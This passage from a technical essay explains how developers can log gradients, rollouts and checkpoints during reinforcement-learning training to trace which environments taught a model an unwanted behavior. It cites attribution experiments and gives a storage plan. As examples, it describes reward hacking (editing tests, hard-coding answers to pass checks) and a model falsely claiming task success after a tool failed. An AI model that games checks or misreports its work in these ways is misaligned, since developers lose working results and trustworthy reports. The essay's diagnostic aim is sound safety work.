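They then used both kinds of score to choose 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. The average result across seven benchmarks was 57.3 with ordinary scores, 63.0 with random selection and 66.9 with corrected scores. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the model got 19% with ordinary scores and 47% with random selection. The examples with the highest ordinary scores were probably too similar to one another. The same thing happened in a smaller experiment on images, where the examples chosen using ordinary scores came from only a few classes.

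These results are a good reason not to judge environment scores by an LDS for individual examples. Removing a random 1% of the data usually leaves near-duplicates of the missing texts in the training set, whereas removing an environment takes out a large group of similar rollouts. However, Heo and colleagues tested only supervised training, and they compared scores with the results of retraining only for small models. They calculated the Llama scores from gradients compressed with LoGra, so an investigator could in principle apply the same correction to a gradient log.

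Environments can also interact. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied reward hacking in reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Hacks that worked on many prompts tended to spread during training, while those that worked on only a few tended to fade, because all the prompts update the same parameters. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model. Whether hacking rose or fell also depended on the learning rate. An environment that rewards a hack could therefore have a large effect in one mixture of environments and little effect in another, so its attribution score from one run may not predict its effect in the next.

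### Retraining in reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues calculated the LDS for reinforcement learning on two simulated robots, with every retrained model collecting new data. Besides their own method, they tested TracIn. On the Ant robot, TracIn scored 0.055, with a reported uncertainty of ±0.102, which is hard to distinguish from the −0.031 for random scores. On HalfCheetah, it scored 0.138 ± 0.037, compared with −0.063 for random scores.

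Their own estimates, which account for how later updates alter an earlier contribution, had correlations of about 0.19 and 0.22. TracIn's problem was therefore plausibly due partly to ignoring later training. In a third simulation, LunarLander, some records that appeared harmful in the short term improved the agent in the long run. Scores from a single round also tended to overestimate the long-term value of records from late in an attempt.

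Scores that correlate weakly with retraining can still be useful. When Liu and colleagues used their scores to filter data in six games and simulations, training reached the same performance with an average of 43% fewer rollouts. In a test on reducing toxic text from a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, filtering made training more than three times as fast. But filtering data for a known goal is easier than finding the source of a behavior, because a filter can be useful even if it misjudges many individual records.

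*Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning* reports a strong correlation with leave-one-out retraining, but the retrained models reused rollouts saved from the original run. This tests whether a method correctly tracks the effects of removing a record through later updates, but not whether it predicts what would happen if the model generated new rollouts.

Replaying saved rollouts and generating new ones can give opposite answers about an environment's effect. For example, an environment's updates might raise test-editing by 0.1 while also teaching the model to solve problems honestly. If a developer removes that environment and replays the saved rollouts from all the others, test-editing falls by 0.1. If the model generates new rollouts instead, it may solve fewer problems, discover test-editing more often and receive rewards that raise test-editing by 0.5. Removing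 the environment would then increase test-editing by a net 0.4.

Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, gives an example of such a reversal in a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain rewards. Rege also proves that when a learner influences its later data, replaying recorded data can't in general reveal the effect of removing an observation, even if we know how likely every possible continuation of the original run was and how the altered learner would respond to each one.

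Rege identifies an exception. An investigator could reweight the recorded data if the learner influences its data only through known action probabilities and the original learner could have taken any action that the altered one might take. Reinforcement learning on language models may come close to meeting these conditions if the trainer saves every token's log-probability. But reweighting would probably become useless in practice after many updates, because the altered model could often produce rollouts that the original one almost never produced.

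### BehaviorTrace

Nautiyal's experiment comes closest to testing a gradient log on a language model trained by reinforcement learning. He used BehaviorTrace, an open-source test program he built, to check whether standard attribution methods could find the rollouts that reinforced a planted behavior.

He first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 200 steps on ten supervised examples to teach it a weak association between the prompt word "frobnitz" and the reply "QZXBT". Then he trained the model for 1,000 GRPO steps, with four rollouts per prompt. During the first 200 of these steps, a randomly chosen half of the rollouts received a bonus of 8 if they contained "QZXBT". An attribution method should find the rollouts that received the bonus. He repeated the experiment with three random seeds (runs 0, 1 and 2).

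The leave-out retraining described above, in which removing the boosted rollouts weakened the behavior, came from an earlier version of the experiment. That version applied the same bonus throughout training, and it predated Nautiyal's checks that each run had started fresh and finished properly. The retraining is good evidence that such bonuses cause the behavior, but it isn't a direct check of the three runs in which he tested the attribution methods.

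### Finding the training steps

Nautiyal first stored one compressed gradient for each training step, so all rollouts in a step got the same score. He ranked the rollouts by score and selected the top N, where N was the number of rollouts that had received the bonus. The table gives the share of selected rollouts that had received the bonus, for runs 0, 1 and 2 in order. The right-hand column covers only steps among the first 200 that had a nonzero gradient.

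| Ranking by | All steps | Early steps with a gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine or dot product with the query | 0.404, 0.383, 0.421 | 0.473, 0.451, 0.460 |
| TRAK-style score | 0.399, 0.384, 0.415 | 0.482, 0.458, 0.441 |
| TracIn with several checkpoints | 0.402, 0.392, 0.413 | 0.472, 0.452, 0.452 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422, 0.396, 0.385 | 0.466, 0.465, 0.450 |
| Random order | 0.087, 0.100, 0.081 | 0.475, 0.476, 0.443 |
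| *Expected by chance* | 0.094, 0.094, 0.086 | 0.472, 0.468, 0.432 |
| *Best possible* | 0.582, 0.572, 0.551 | 0.582, 0.572, 0.551 |

Over the whole run, gradient size alone beat chance by about as much as the methods that used a query. Selecting rollouts at random from the early steps with a gradient would score about 0.46, higher than any method scored over the whole run. The better-than-chance scores therefore show only that the methods could separate those steps from the others.

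Among the early steps, every method scored within about 0.03 of chance. Even a perfect ranking of steps would have scored only about 0.11 above chance, because each step's single vector combined boosted and ordinary rollouts. These results show that one vector per step is too coarse to find individual rollouts, but they provide little evidence about whether a separate vector for each rollout would work.

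Nautiyal also included a baseline modeled on the method of Hu and colleagues, which considers only recent rollouts. Over the whole run, it found none of the boosted rollouts, because they all came from the first 200 steps.

### Finding the rollouts

To test finer attribution, Nautiyal computed a separate gradient for each rollout at step 100. His training logs contained only hashes, short codes that can identify a text but not reproduce it, so he had the saved model generate new rollouts. He then measured how often a method ranked a rollout containing "QZXBT" above one without it from the same group. Random scores would give a value of 0.5.

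By then, between 82% and 93% of responses contained the word, so a response without it was unusual for the model. Fluency, which Nautiyal measured as the average log-probability of a response's tokens, was therefore a confound. In one set of rollouts from run 2, fluency alone scored 0.724 and gradient size scored 0.721. The cosine with the query scored 0.652, or 0.669 after he subtracted the group's average gradient. In all three runs, fluency did at least as well as every gradient method tested on the same rollouts.

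Nautiyal then removed the part of each score that fluency could explain. He also built the query from two sentences that differed only in the planted word. The table gives the results with 95% confidence intervals.

| Ranking by | Run 0 | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction (cosine with the query) | 0.486 (0.415–0.570) | 0.624 (0.548–0.700) | 0.629 (0.573–0.688) |
| Gradient size | 0.726 (0.655–0.787) | 0.524 (0.428–0.615) | 0.737 (0.684–0.789) |

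Size worked in run 0, direction worked in run 1, and both worked in run 2. Before the experiment, Nautiyal set the standard that direction should clearly beat both chance and size, but it didn't do so in any run.

The result also varied between sets of rollouts from the same model. When he generated a new set from the run 1 model, the score for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which was no longer distinguishable from chance. The confidence intervals didn't capture this variation because he had calculated them by resampling a single set. Someone who tested only one set could have reported that attribution worked or that it failed, depending on the set.

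### Finding the tokens

The clearest positive result came from the gradient of the planted word alone. Nautiyal compared it with two queries, one using "QZXBT" where it occurred in the model's real responses and the other using an artificial response that began with the word. Across the three runs, the cosines were 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295 with the real-response query, and −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111 with the artificial one.

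The query therefore has to reproduce the context in which the behavior occurs. In run 2, the artificial query pointed slightly away from the gradient of the real behavior, so an investigator using it could have concluded that the responsible rollouts had discouraged the word. The positive result is consistent with the evidence that the gradient of a long response obscures the relevant tokens. But it shows only that gradients for the same word are similar, not that a method can use them to identify the responsible rollouts. A single repeated word may also be unusually easy to match because the model uses the same parameters to read and produce each token.

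### A record of the wrong parameters

An early version of the program kept only the first 65,536 entries of each gradient. A language model's parameters usually start with a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, so those entries covered only about 43 tokens, and the planted word wasn't among them. Every result from that version was worthless because the relevant gradients hadn't been recorded.

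Nautiyal fixed the problem by compressing the whole gradient into 65,536 numbers with CountSketch. The old and new records were the same size, so the error would have been easy to overlook in a log of a real training run. A developer could guard against it by planting a harmless behavior in a small test run and checking that its gradient survives compression.

Nautiyal's checks also found that one run had silently resumed from an earlier, interrupted attempt and mixed checkpoints and labels from both. The run had passed a simple check that training had taken place, but he excluded it. The developer of a long run could easily make this mistake, and the log of a run that has stopped and restarted could contain the same mixture.

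### From one planted word to many environments

The experiment is carefully controlled but narrow. One researcher tested one 1.5-billion-parameter model, one planted token and one reinforcement-learning algorithm. The rollout results come from newly generated text at a single checkpoint, and he tested only cosine similarity with the fluency controls. Finding this behavior also didn't require gradients, since a text search combined with the advantages would have identified almost all the boosted rollouts. The most important limitation for a gradient log is that he didn't compare environments.

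The problem with gradient size is likely to arise with environments too if the trainer divides advantages by their spread. An environment whose tasks the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails would have many groups with unequal rewards, so it would tend to produce large updates. Size may be a worse guide to the responsible environment than it was to the planted steps, because in Nautiyal's experiment the bonus itself created many of the unequal rewards. In a mixture, an ordinary mathematics environment could easily produce larger gradients than the one with the faulty grader.

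The near-chance results within the early steps would not carry over directly, since a log with one vector per environment can separate environments that share a batch. The unstable results for rollouts also don't show that environment scores would be equally unstable. Adding up thousands of rollouts would strengthen a weak but consistent signal, but it would not remove a bias that affected every rollout in the same way, such as a preference for fluent text. Nautiyal's data can't show how much of the signal would remain.

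The planted behavior ended up much stronger in some runs than in others. A log could in principle describe correctly what happened in each run, but a score from one run would not reliably predict how strong the behavior would be after retraining. A developer with a single production run can't repeat it with other seeds, but can at least build the query from several independent sets of responses and check whether the same environments rank highest each time.

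### The test nobody has published

No published study appears to have logged gradients by environment during a reinforcement-learning run and then used the log to explain a behavior noticed later. Related work uses gradients for other purposes. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* filters rollouts during training with a validation set chosen in advance. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) uses previously collected rollouts to estimate which prompts will be most useful for further training. Bergson can store gradients as a model trains, but EleutherAI's LDS results come from supervised fine-tuning.

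*SimHack* (2026) tries to predict reward hacking before reinforcement learning begins, including which prompts are most likely to spread it to others. Its highest-ranked prompt asked for a program to count the ways of coloring a grid. One solution returned stored answers for three grid sizes and zero for every other. Among answers in this environment that passed only the example tests, genuine but incorrect attempts were more common than obvious cheats, yet the cheats eventually dominated training. How often a behavior appears at the start can therefore be misleading. A developer could also compare a gradient log's ranking with this kind of forecast, which requires no stored gradients from the run.

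A direct test of gradient logging would be feasible on a small model. Researchers could train the model on 20 environments, plant a behavior in one, and have someone who doesn't know which one build a query from the finished model's responses. They could then compare the log's ranking of the environments with rankings by gradient size and text search, and retrain without each environment using several seeds. With three seeds, this would take 60 retraining runs. A random ranking would put the right environment first one time in 20, so the researchers would need to repeat the test with the behavior planted in different environments. The test would be more informative if the behavior had no distinctive words and was rewarded in two environments in some of the runs.

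## What must be decided before training starts?

Investigators can choose how to measure a behavior after they notice it, but they can only work with what the trainer saved. Nautiyal had to generate new rollouts for part of his analysis because his logs contained hashes of the originals instead of their text. Saving the text takes little storage, even in a much larger run. For a run of 5,000 steps and about 5 billion tokens, storing each token's ID and log-probability at four bytes each takes about 41 gigabytes, less than half the size of one checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter model with its optimizer state.

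### Permanent and reversible choices

The table separates the choices that a developer can't change after the run from those that can wait.

| Choice | What a poor choice rules out | Cheapest safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| **Permanent** | | |
| Labels on rollouts | Separating tasks, suppliers or grader versions within an environment | Save a task ID, supplier and grader version with every rollout |
| Rollout text and rewards | Reading transcripts, recomputing gradients, testing a corrected grader | Save token IDs, token log-probabilities, each part of the reward and the final advantage |
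| Batch order | Replaying the run, estimating how later training changed an early contribution | Save the list of rollout IDs for every update |
| Unit of the log | Finding contributions that cancel within an environment | Store separate vectors for a random sample of rollouts |
| Layers in the log | Tracing a behavior that depends on the omitted parameters | Include every parameter that training changes |
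| Projection and seed | Lengthening the vectors later; any new query, if the seed or code goes missing | Archive the matrices or the code, with one test gradient and its projection |
| Optimizer state | Reproducing Adam's rescaling | Save it with every checkpoint |
| Learning rates and clipping factors | Comparing contributions from different steps | Save a few numbers per update |
| Checkpoints | Computing query gradients for the right stage of training | Save them at regular intervals |
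| Environment code | Retraining without a suspect | Archive every version of each environment and grader |
| **Reversible** | | |
| Measure of the behavior | Nothing | Store vectors instead of scores |
| Grouping of environments | Nothing, if the labels are fine enough | Log small units and add them up later |
| Normalization of scores | Nothing, if it happens at query time | Store vectors at their original length |
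| Layers used in a query | Nothing, if the log keeps them apart | Store a separate section for each weight matrix |

Labels are easy to get wrong because the right level of detail depends on the fault. Suppose a spreadsheet environment contains exercises from two suppliers, and only one supplier's answer checks are faulty. If the trainer adds up the gradients from all the exercises under the label "spreadsheet", the sound exercises may hide the effect of the faulty ones. If it keeps a separate vector for each supplier, an investigator can still add the two to get the environment's total. Labels that seem slightly too specific are therefore safer.

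A developer who accepts the software's defaults can also make permanent choices without noticing. According to EleutherAI's documentation for its Bergson library, the default settings store a 16 × 16 table for each weight matrix, omit gradients for bias parameters, and use the ordinary cross-entropy loss. If the user names a column of rewards, the library instead uses the Dr. GRPO loss, which omits the division by the spread of the rewards. If training used standard GRPO, the stored gradients for two rollouts with rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 would be a hundredth of their true size. A developer should therefore compute the logged gradients from the same loss as the training update.

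Another setting in the library projects the whole model's gradient into a single vector instead of keeping a section for each weight matrix. This saves space, but the user can't separate the layers afterward. By contrast, the user can wait until query time to decide which modules to include, whether to scale the gradients to length 1, and how to combine several queries.

### Computing the gradients later

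A developer could also save the rollouts and checkpoints and compute gradients only when a question arises. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest using saved intermediate checkpoints to approximate In-Run Data Shapley scores when the validation data become available only after training.

This approach leaves nearly every analytical choice open. An investigator can include different layers, try a log-odds loss or give more weight to certain tokens. If the first attempt contains a bug, they can fix it and start again. With only one query, they can also skip compressing the gradients and use EleutherAI's library to score each one and then discard it.

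Most of the compute goes to a new pass over the data. At the top speed that Choe and colleagues reported for LoGra, 5 billion tokens would take about 300 hours on one A100 processor, or five hours on 64. That seems practical for an occasional investigation, especially if the investigator stores the results for later queries. If the investigator suspects only a few environments, the pass can cover just the rollouts from those environments.

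Saved text also allows searches that need no training gradients, such as the keyword search that beat gradient cosine similarity on EleutherAI's GPT-2 leaderboard. On the same leaderboard, a method that compares the model's internal activations had a linear datamodeling score of 0.157, practically the same as gradient cosine similarity. These results come from supervised training, but they are a good reason to keep transcripts even if a developer also logs gradients.

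Gradients are less accurate if they are computed from a checkpoint instead of the model that generated the rollout. Suppose a model has one parameter, the log-odds of using a trick. If the trick has probability p, the gradient of its log-probability is 1 − p. When the model discovers the trick, p is 0.1 and the gradient is 0.9. By the next checkpoint, p has risen to 0.9, so the recomputed gradient is 0.1, a ninth of the original. The environment where the model learned the trick gets far too little credit because the model learned it so quickly.

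Using the earlier checkpoint causes the opposite error. If p was 0.05 there, the recomputed gradient is 0.95 for every rollout in the interval. That is nearly right for the first rollouts, but almost five times too large for a rollout generated when p was already 0.8. An investigator can compute the ranking from both checkpoints and, if the rankings differ, restart from the earlier checkpoint and repeat the updates in between using the saved rollouts and advantages. This gives gradients at approximately the original parameters without regenerating or regrading the rollouts.

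*Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* also relies on saved rollouts, but it uses them to choose data for the next stage of training rather than to reconstruct the effect of a past update.

Repeated calculations may not match the originals exactly. EleutherAI warns that, with optimized attention code, some models give inconsistent gradients when padding (filler that makes texts in a batch equal in length) changes. Its library includes a test for this problem and a setting that avoids it. A developer who may want to repeat updates should save how the trainer grouped rollouts into batches, and check that the repeated updates produce the next saved checkpoint.

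### Log, recompute or replay

A gradient log avoids these errors in the contributions, but computing the query gradients still requires checkpoints. A more ambitious option is to replay the whole run with a method such as MAGIC.

| Approach | Extra work during training | Work for a new behavior | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient log and checkpoints | Separating and compressing gradients | Query gradients and dot products | The trainer fixes the loss, layers and projection in advance |
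| Rollouts and checkpoints | Almost none | A pass over the saved rollouts | Gradients come from nearby parameters |
| All of these | Separating and compressing gradients | Dot products first, then recomputation for suspects | The trainer is more complicated |
| Full replay | Saving batch order and complete optimizer states | Repeating the updates and working backward through them | The run is hard to reproduce exactly |

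Stored gradients also let later analysis run on much smaller hardware. When Wang and colleagues compared data value embedding with LoGra, computing the embeddings from saved gradients took at most 0.84 gigabytes of GPU memory, while LoGra needed 63.6 gigabytes. Saving the gradients during training took 64.6 gigabytes, but training required a large GPU anyway.

EleutherAI generally recommends the method closest to full differentiation through training that the user can feasibly run. For many queries, it recommends a reusable store of gradients. The first recommendation is based mainly on supervised tests, where MAGIC is far more accurate than competing methods. In one case study, EleutherAI fine-tuned a LoRA adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, mostly related to hazardous biology, and used MAGIC to score individual tokens. Retraining without the top-scoring 10% of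 tokens raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003.

That result is convincing, but the batch settings imply only about 1,000 updates to a small set of parameters. The reinforcement-learning run considered here has almost 40 times as many tokens and changes the whole model. MAGIC also requires a special trainer with differentiable updates. Bergson's page on MAGIC recommends larger batches, gradient clipping and tuned weight decay, among other changes, to make the final model depend more smoothly on the data. Some of these changes affect what the model learns, so a developer would have to adopt them before training. EleutherAI provides a command that estimates a run's smoothness, and a developer could try it on a small pilot.

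If a developer can keep only one record, it should be the rollouts and checkpoints. The developer can use them to compute an approximate gradient log later, but can't recover the rollouts from a gradient log. Both approaches need the checkpoints, and the rollout text takes up little space, so a developer who logs gradients should keep the rollouts too. Logging gradients during training makes them more accurate and queries faster, but it slows down training. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how far the model moves between checkpoints and how many behaviors the developer expects to investigate.

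### DABGO

Developers can also look for influential training data by changing the finished model and observing how its predictions on the data change. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes DABGO, a method that uses this idea and needs no gradient log.

One method for tracing a generated text to training data uses two copies of the model. Researchers train one copy for ten steps to make the text more likely and the other for ten steps to make it less likely, while limiting changes to parameters that matter for the training data in general. They then measure the loss of every training text under both copies and rank the texts by the absolute difference. The method assumes that if learning or unlearning the generated text strongly changes the loss on a training text, that training text also strongly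 influenced the generated one.

Berdoz and colleagues tested DABGO on GPT-2-style models trained from scratch on Wikipedia abstracts or books from Project Gutenberg. To measure quality, they trained the original model for one more step on the highest-ranked texts and recorded how much the probability of the generated text changed. With ten Wikipedia texts, the average change was 77.7% for DABGO, 57.0% for BM25, 8.9% for the gradient method TrackStar and 8.8% for random texts. BM25 did better when they used only the highest-ranked text. On the Gutenberg data, where similarity of style mattered more, the change with ten texts was 355% for DABGO and 216% for Gecko, which searches by meaning.

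This measure counts increases and decreases alike, so a high score doesn't show that the selected texts made the generated text more likely. The researchers also retrained Gutenberg models without each method's top 20, 50 or 100 texts. Removing DABGO's selections raised the loss on the generated text more than removing the other methods' selections did. This is stronger evidence, but the test covered only four generated texts.

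Berdoz and colleagues didn't test DABGO on reinforcement-learning data, and apparently no one else has. Its published score would be unsuitable for tracing environments because it has no sign and ignores advantages. Suppose making a bad response slightly more likely raises the log-probability of two rollouts from one environment by 0.02 and 0.03. If the first had an advantage of 1 and the second −1, training reinforced the first and discouraged the second. The absolute changes add up to 0.05, which makes the environment seem influential. Multiplying each change by the rollout's advantage and adding the results gives 0.02 − 0.03 = −0.01, so the environment slightly discouraged the behavior.

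The corrected calculation approximates the dot product used throughout gradient logging. Moving the model's parameters a small distance ε along the query gradient q changes a rollout's log-probability by about ε(q · g), where g is the gradient of that log-probability. An investigator could therefore estimate first-order scores at each checkpoint by evaluating the nearby rollouts under two slightly altered models. They would still have to apply each rollout's length and batch weights, and Adam's rescaling. EleutherAI's library includes a tool for moving a model's parameters along a gradient and back.

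This would avoid both compression and backward passes over the rollouts, but each new query would need two full passes over the data. Berdoz and colleagues consider that impractical for industrial pretraining, where datasets contain hundreds of billions of tokens. Reinforcement-learning runs are often much smaller, so two passes per query could be acceptable for them. The method still can't detect interactions between rollouts, and rounding errors could hide the very small changes in log-probability.

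### Preparing for an unknown behavior

Since nobody knows which parameters will matter, the log should cover all of them. The trainer can check that the log includes every parameter the optimizer updates, and stop the run if any are missing. This would have caught the error in Nautiyal's early version, which recorded only the start of each gradient. Parameters that don't fit LoGra's method can go into a separate compressed section.

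A sample of rollout-level records helps an investigator see individual contributions that are combined in an environment's sum. The trainer should choose the sample at random, before the rewards are known, so that it includes ordinary rollouts as well as surprising ones. It should also take a minimum number from each environment and record each rollout's chance of selection. If the trainer logs one in ten rollouts from a small environment and one in a hundred from a large one, an investigator can multiply the logged contributions by 10 and 100, respectively, to estimate each environment's total.

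A random sample can miss rare events. If a trick appears in 100 rollouts and the trainer logs a random 1% of all rollouts, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains none of the 100. The trainer could therefore also log a second sample, made up of the rollouts with the largest positive advantages in each environment. An investigator should keep this sample separate from the random one when estimating totals. If neither sample contains the trick, an investigator can still look for it in the full set of saved transcripts.

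The developer should also test the log early in the run on behaviors whose source is known. For instance, if only one environment rewards ending an answer with a unit of measurement, the developer could build a query for that habit after a few hundred steps and check whether that environment ranks first. They should also compare the sum of all scores with the actual change in the measure of that habit. If either check fails, the developer can repair the log while most of the run is still ahead.

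A developer could rehearse regularly by adapting the scoring step of *Learning from the Right Rollouts* to a handful of known behaviors at each checkpoint. That method uses the scores to discard rollouts, but the developer should only monitor them, because discarding rollouts would change the run and make the known behaviors less useful as tests.

The rehearsals should include several types of behavior, such as a word, an output format, a tool action and a trait that needs a judge. Nautiyal's checklist also includes calculating in advance what a random ranking and a perfect ranking would score, to avoid a gap between them as narrow as the one in his step-level test. If only three environments contributed to a rehearsal, ranking the correct environment first would be weak evidence, because a random ranking does so a third of the time.

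The archived test gradient is a better check of the storage than using a logged example as the query and seeing whether it ranks first, which can fail even when the log is correct. Wang and colleagues applied data value embedding to a GPT-2 model and used a training text about a military video game as the query. That text ranked first after the second and third passes through the data. After the first pass, a similar text about war history ranked higher, because later training had reduced the game text's influence.

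### A plan for a run of 5,000 steps

Suppose a developer is about to train an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO and AdamW on 40 environments. Each step uses 64 prompts with 8 rollouts each, followed by one update. A reasonable plan would save the following:

| Record | When | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Token IDs and log-probabilities, rewards, advantages and labels | Every rollout | 41 GB |
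| Two vectors per environment, for positive and negative advantages | Every update | Up to 210 GB |
| Separate vectors for a random 5% of rollouts | Every update | 67 GB |
| Batch order, learning rate, clipping factor and number of rollouts | Every update | Under 1 GB |
| Model parameters and optimizer state | At the start and every 100 steps | 4.9 TB |
| Projection matrices, training code, environments and graders | Once, and after every change | Depends on the environments |

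At each update, the trainer goes through the environments one at a time. It computes the full gradient for an environment's positive-advantage rollouts, divides it by Adam's √v from the previous step and projects it, then does the same for the negative-advantage rollouts. The projection reduces the gradient of each of the model's 224 weight matrices to a 32 × 32 table, and the gradients of all the other parameters together to another 32,768 numbers.

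For each sampled rollout, the trainer stores the rescaled gradient of the log-probability separately from the advantage. This plan adds more work to the training loop than LoGra's shortcuts do, so the developer should measure the slowdown in a pilot and sample fewer rollouts if the slowdown is too large.

Checkpoints every 100 steps may be too far apart to show how the model changed when it suddenly discovered a trick. The trainer could also save a temporary checkpoint every 20 steps and keep only the latest five. If an environment's average reward jumped, the trainer would keep those five permanently, so the investigator would have the model from before and after the discovery. The regular checkpoints are still necessary because a flattering tone or a strange metaphor might develop without a jump in reward.

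Before the main run, the developer plants a harmless habit in one environment of a small pilot and uses the log to trace it. At step 200 of the main run, they run practice queries on a few known habits. They also check that the number of recorded rollouts, including those with zero advantage, equals 512 times the number of steps. A mismatch could mean the run resumed from an old attempt, as one of Nautiyal's runs did.

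Months later, users notice that the model sometimes claims to have completed a task when a tool has failed. The investigators start by searching the text of the saved rollouts for failed tool calls followed by claims of success, and look at the advantages of those rollouts. They then collect 200 responses from the finished model, have a judge grade them for honesty and randomly split them into two halves. For each half, they compute a query gradient at all 51 regular checkpoints, project it and take its dot products with the logged vectors. They first check that the scores roughly add up to the change in the measure, allowing for momentum and weight decay.

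Suppose the ranking includes these four environments:

| Environment | Score from first half | Score from second half | Rank by gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 0.41 | 0.37 | 9 |
| Mathematics | 0.30 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Spreadsheets | 0.22 | 0.25 | 14 |
| Code repair | −0.18 | −0.15 | 2 |

Customer support and spreadsheets are the most likely sources of the behavior, because they score high on both halves of the responses and their gradients aren't unusually large. The investigators shouldn't give much weight to the score for mathematics, because it depends heavily on which responses they use and mathematics has the largest gradients. Code repair appears to have discouraged the behavior. The investigators read the transcripts from customer support and spreadsheets, starting with the sampled rollouts that scored highest, and check whether the graders verify that the task was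 done.

The log also shows that most of the two suspects' scores built up between steps 1,200 and 1,500. The investigators therefore restart from the checkpoint at step 1,200 and train for 300 steps in five ways: with all environments, without customer support, without spreadsheets, without both, and without an unrelated environment of similar size. The model generates new rollouts each time, and prompts from the remaining environments replace those removed. With three random seeds, this takes 15 runs and 4,500 steps in total, slightly fewer steps than the original training. Repeating the full run without each of the 40 environments in turn, also with three seeds, would take 600,000 steps.

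If leaving out customer support reduces the false claims much more than leaving out the unrelated environment, the investigators have good evidence that customer support contributed to the claims during those 300 steps. If the claims become rarer only when both suspected environments are left out, either one is probably enough to teach the behavior. If none of the removals makes a difference, the investigators can use the saved rollouts to recompute gradients with another loss. They can also search the steps before 1,200 for environments that made the misleading rollouts more likely.
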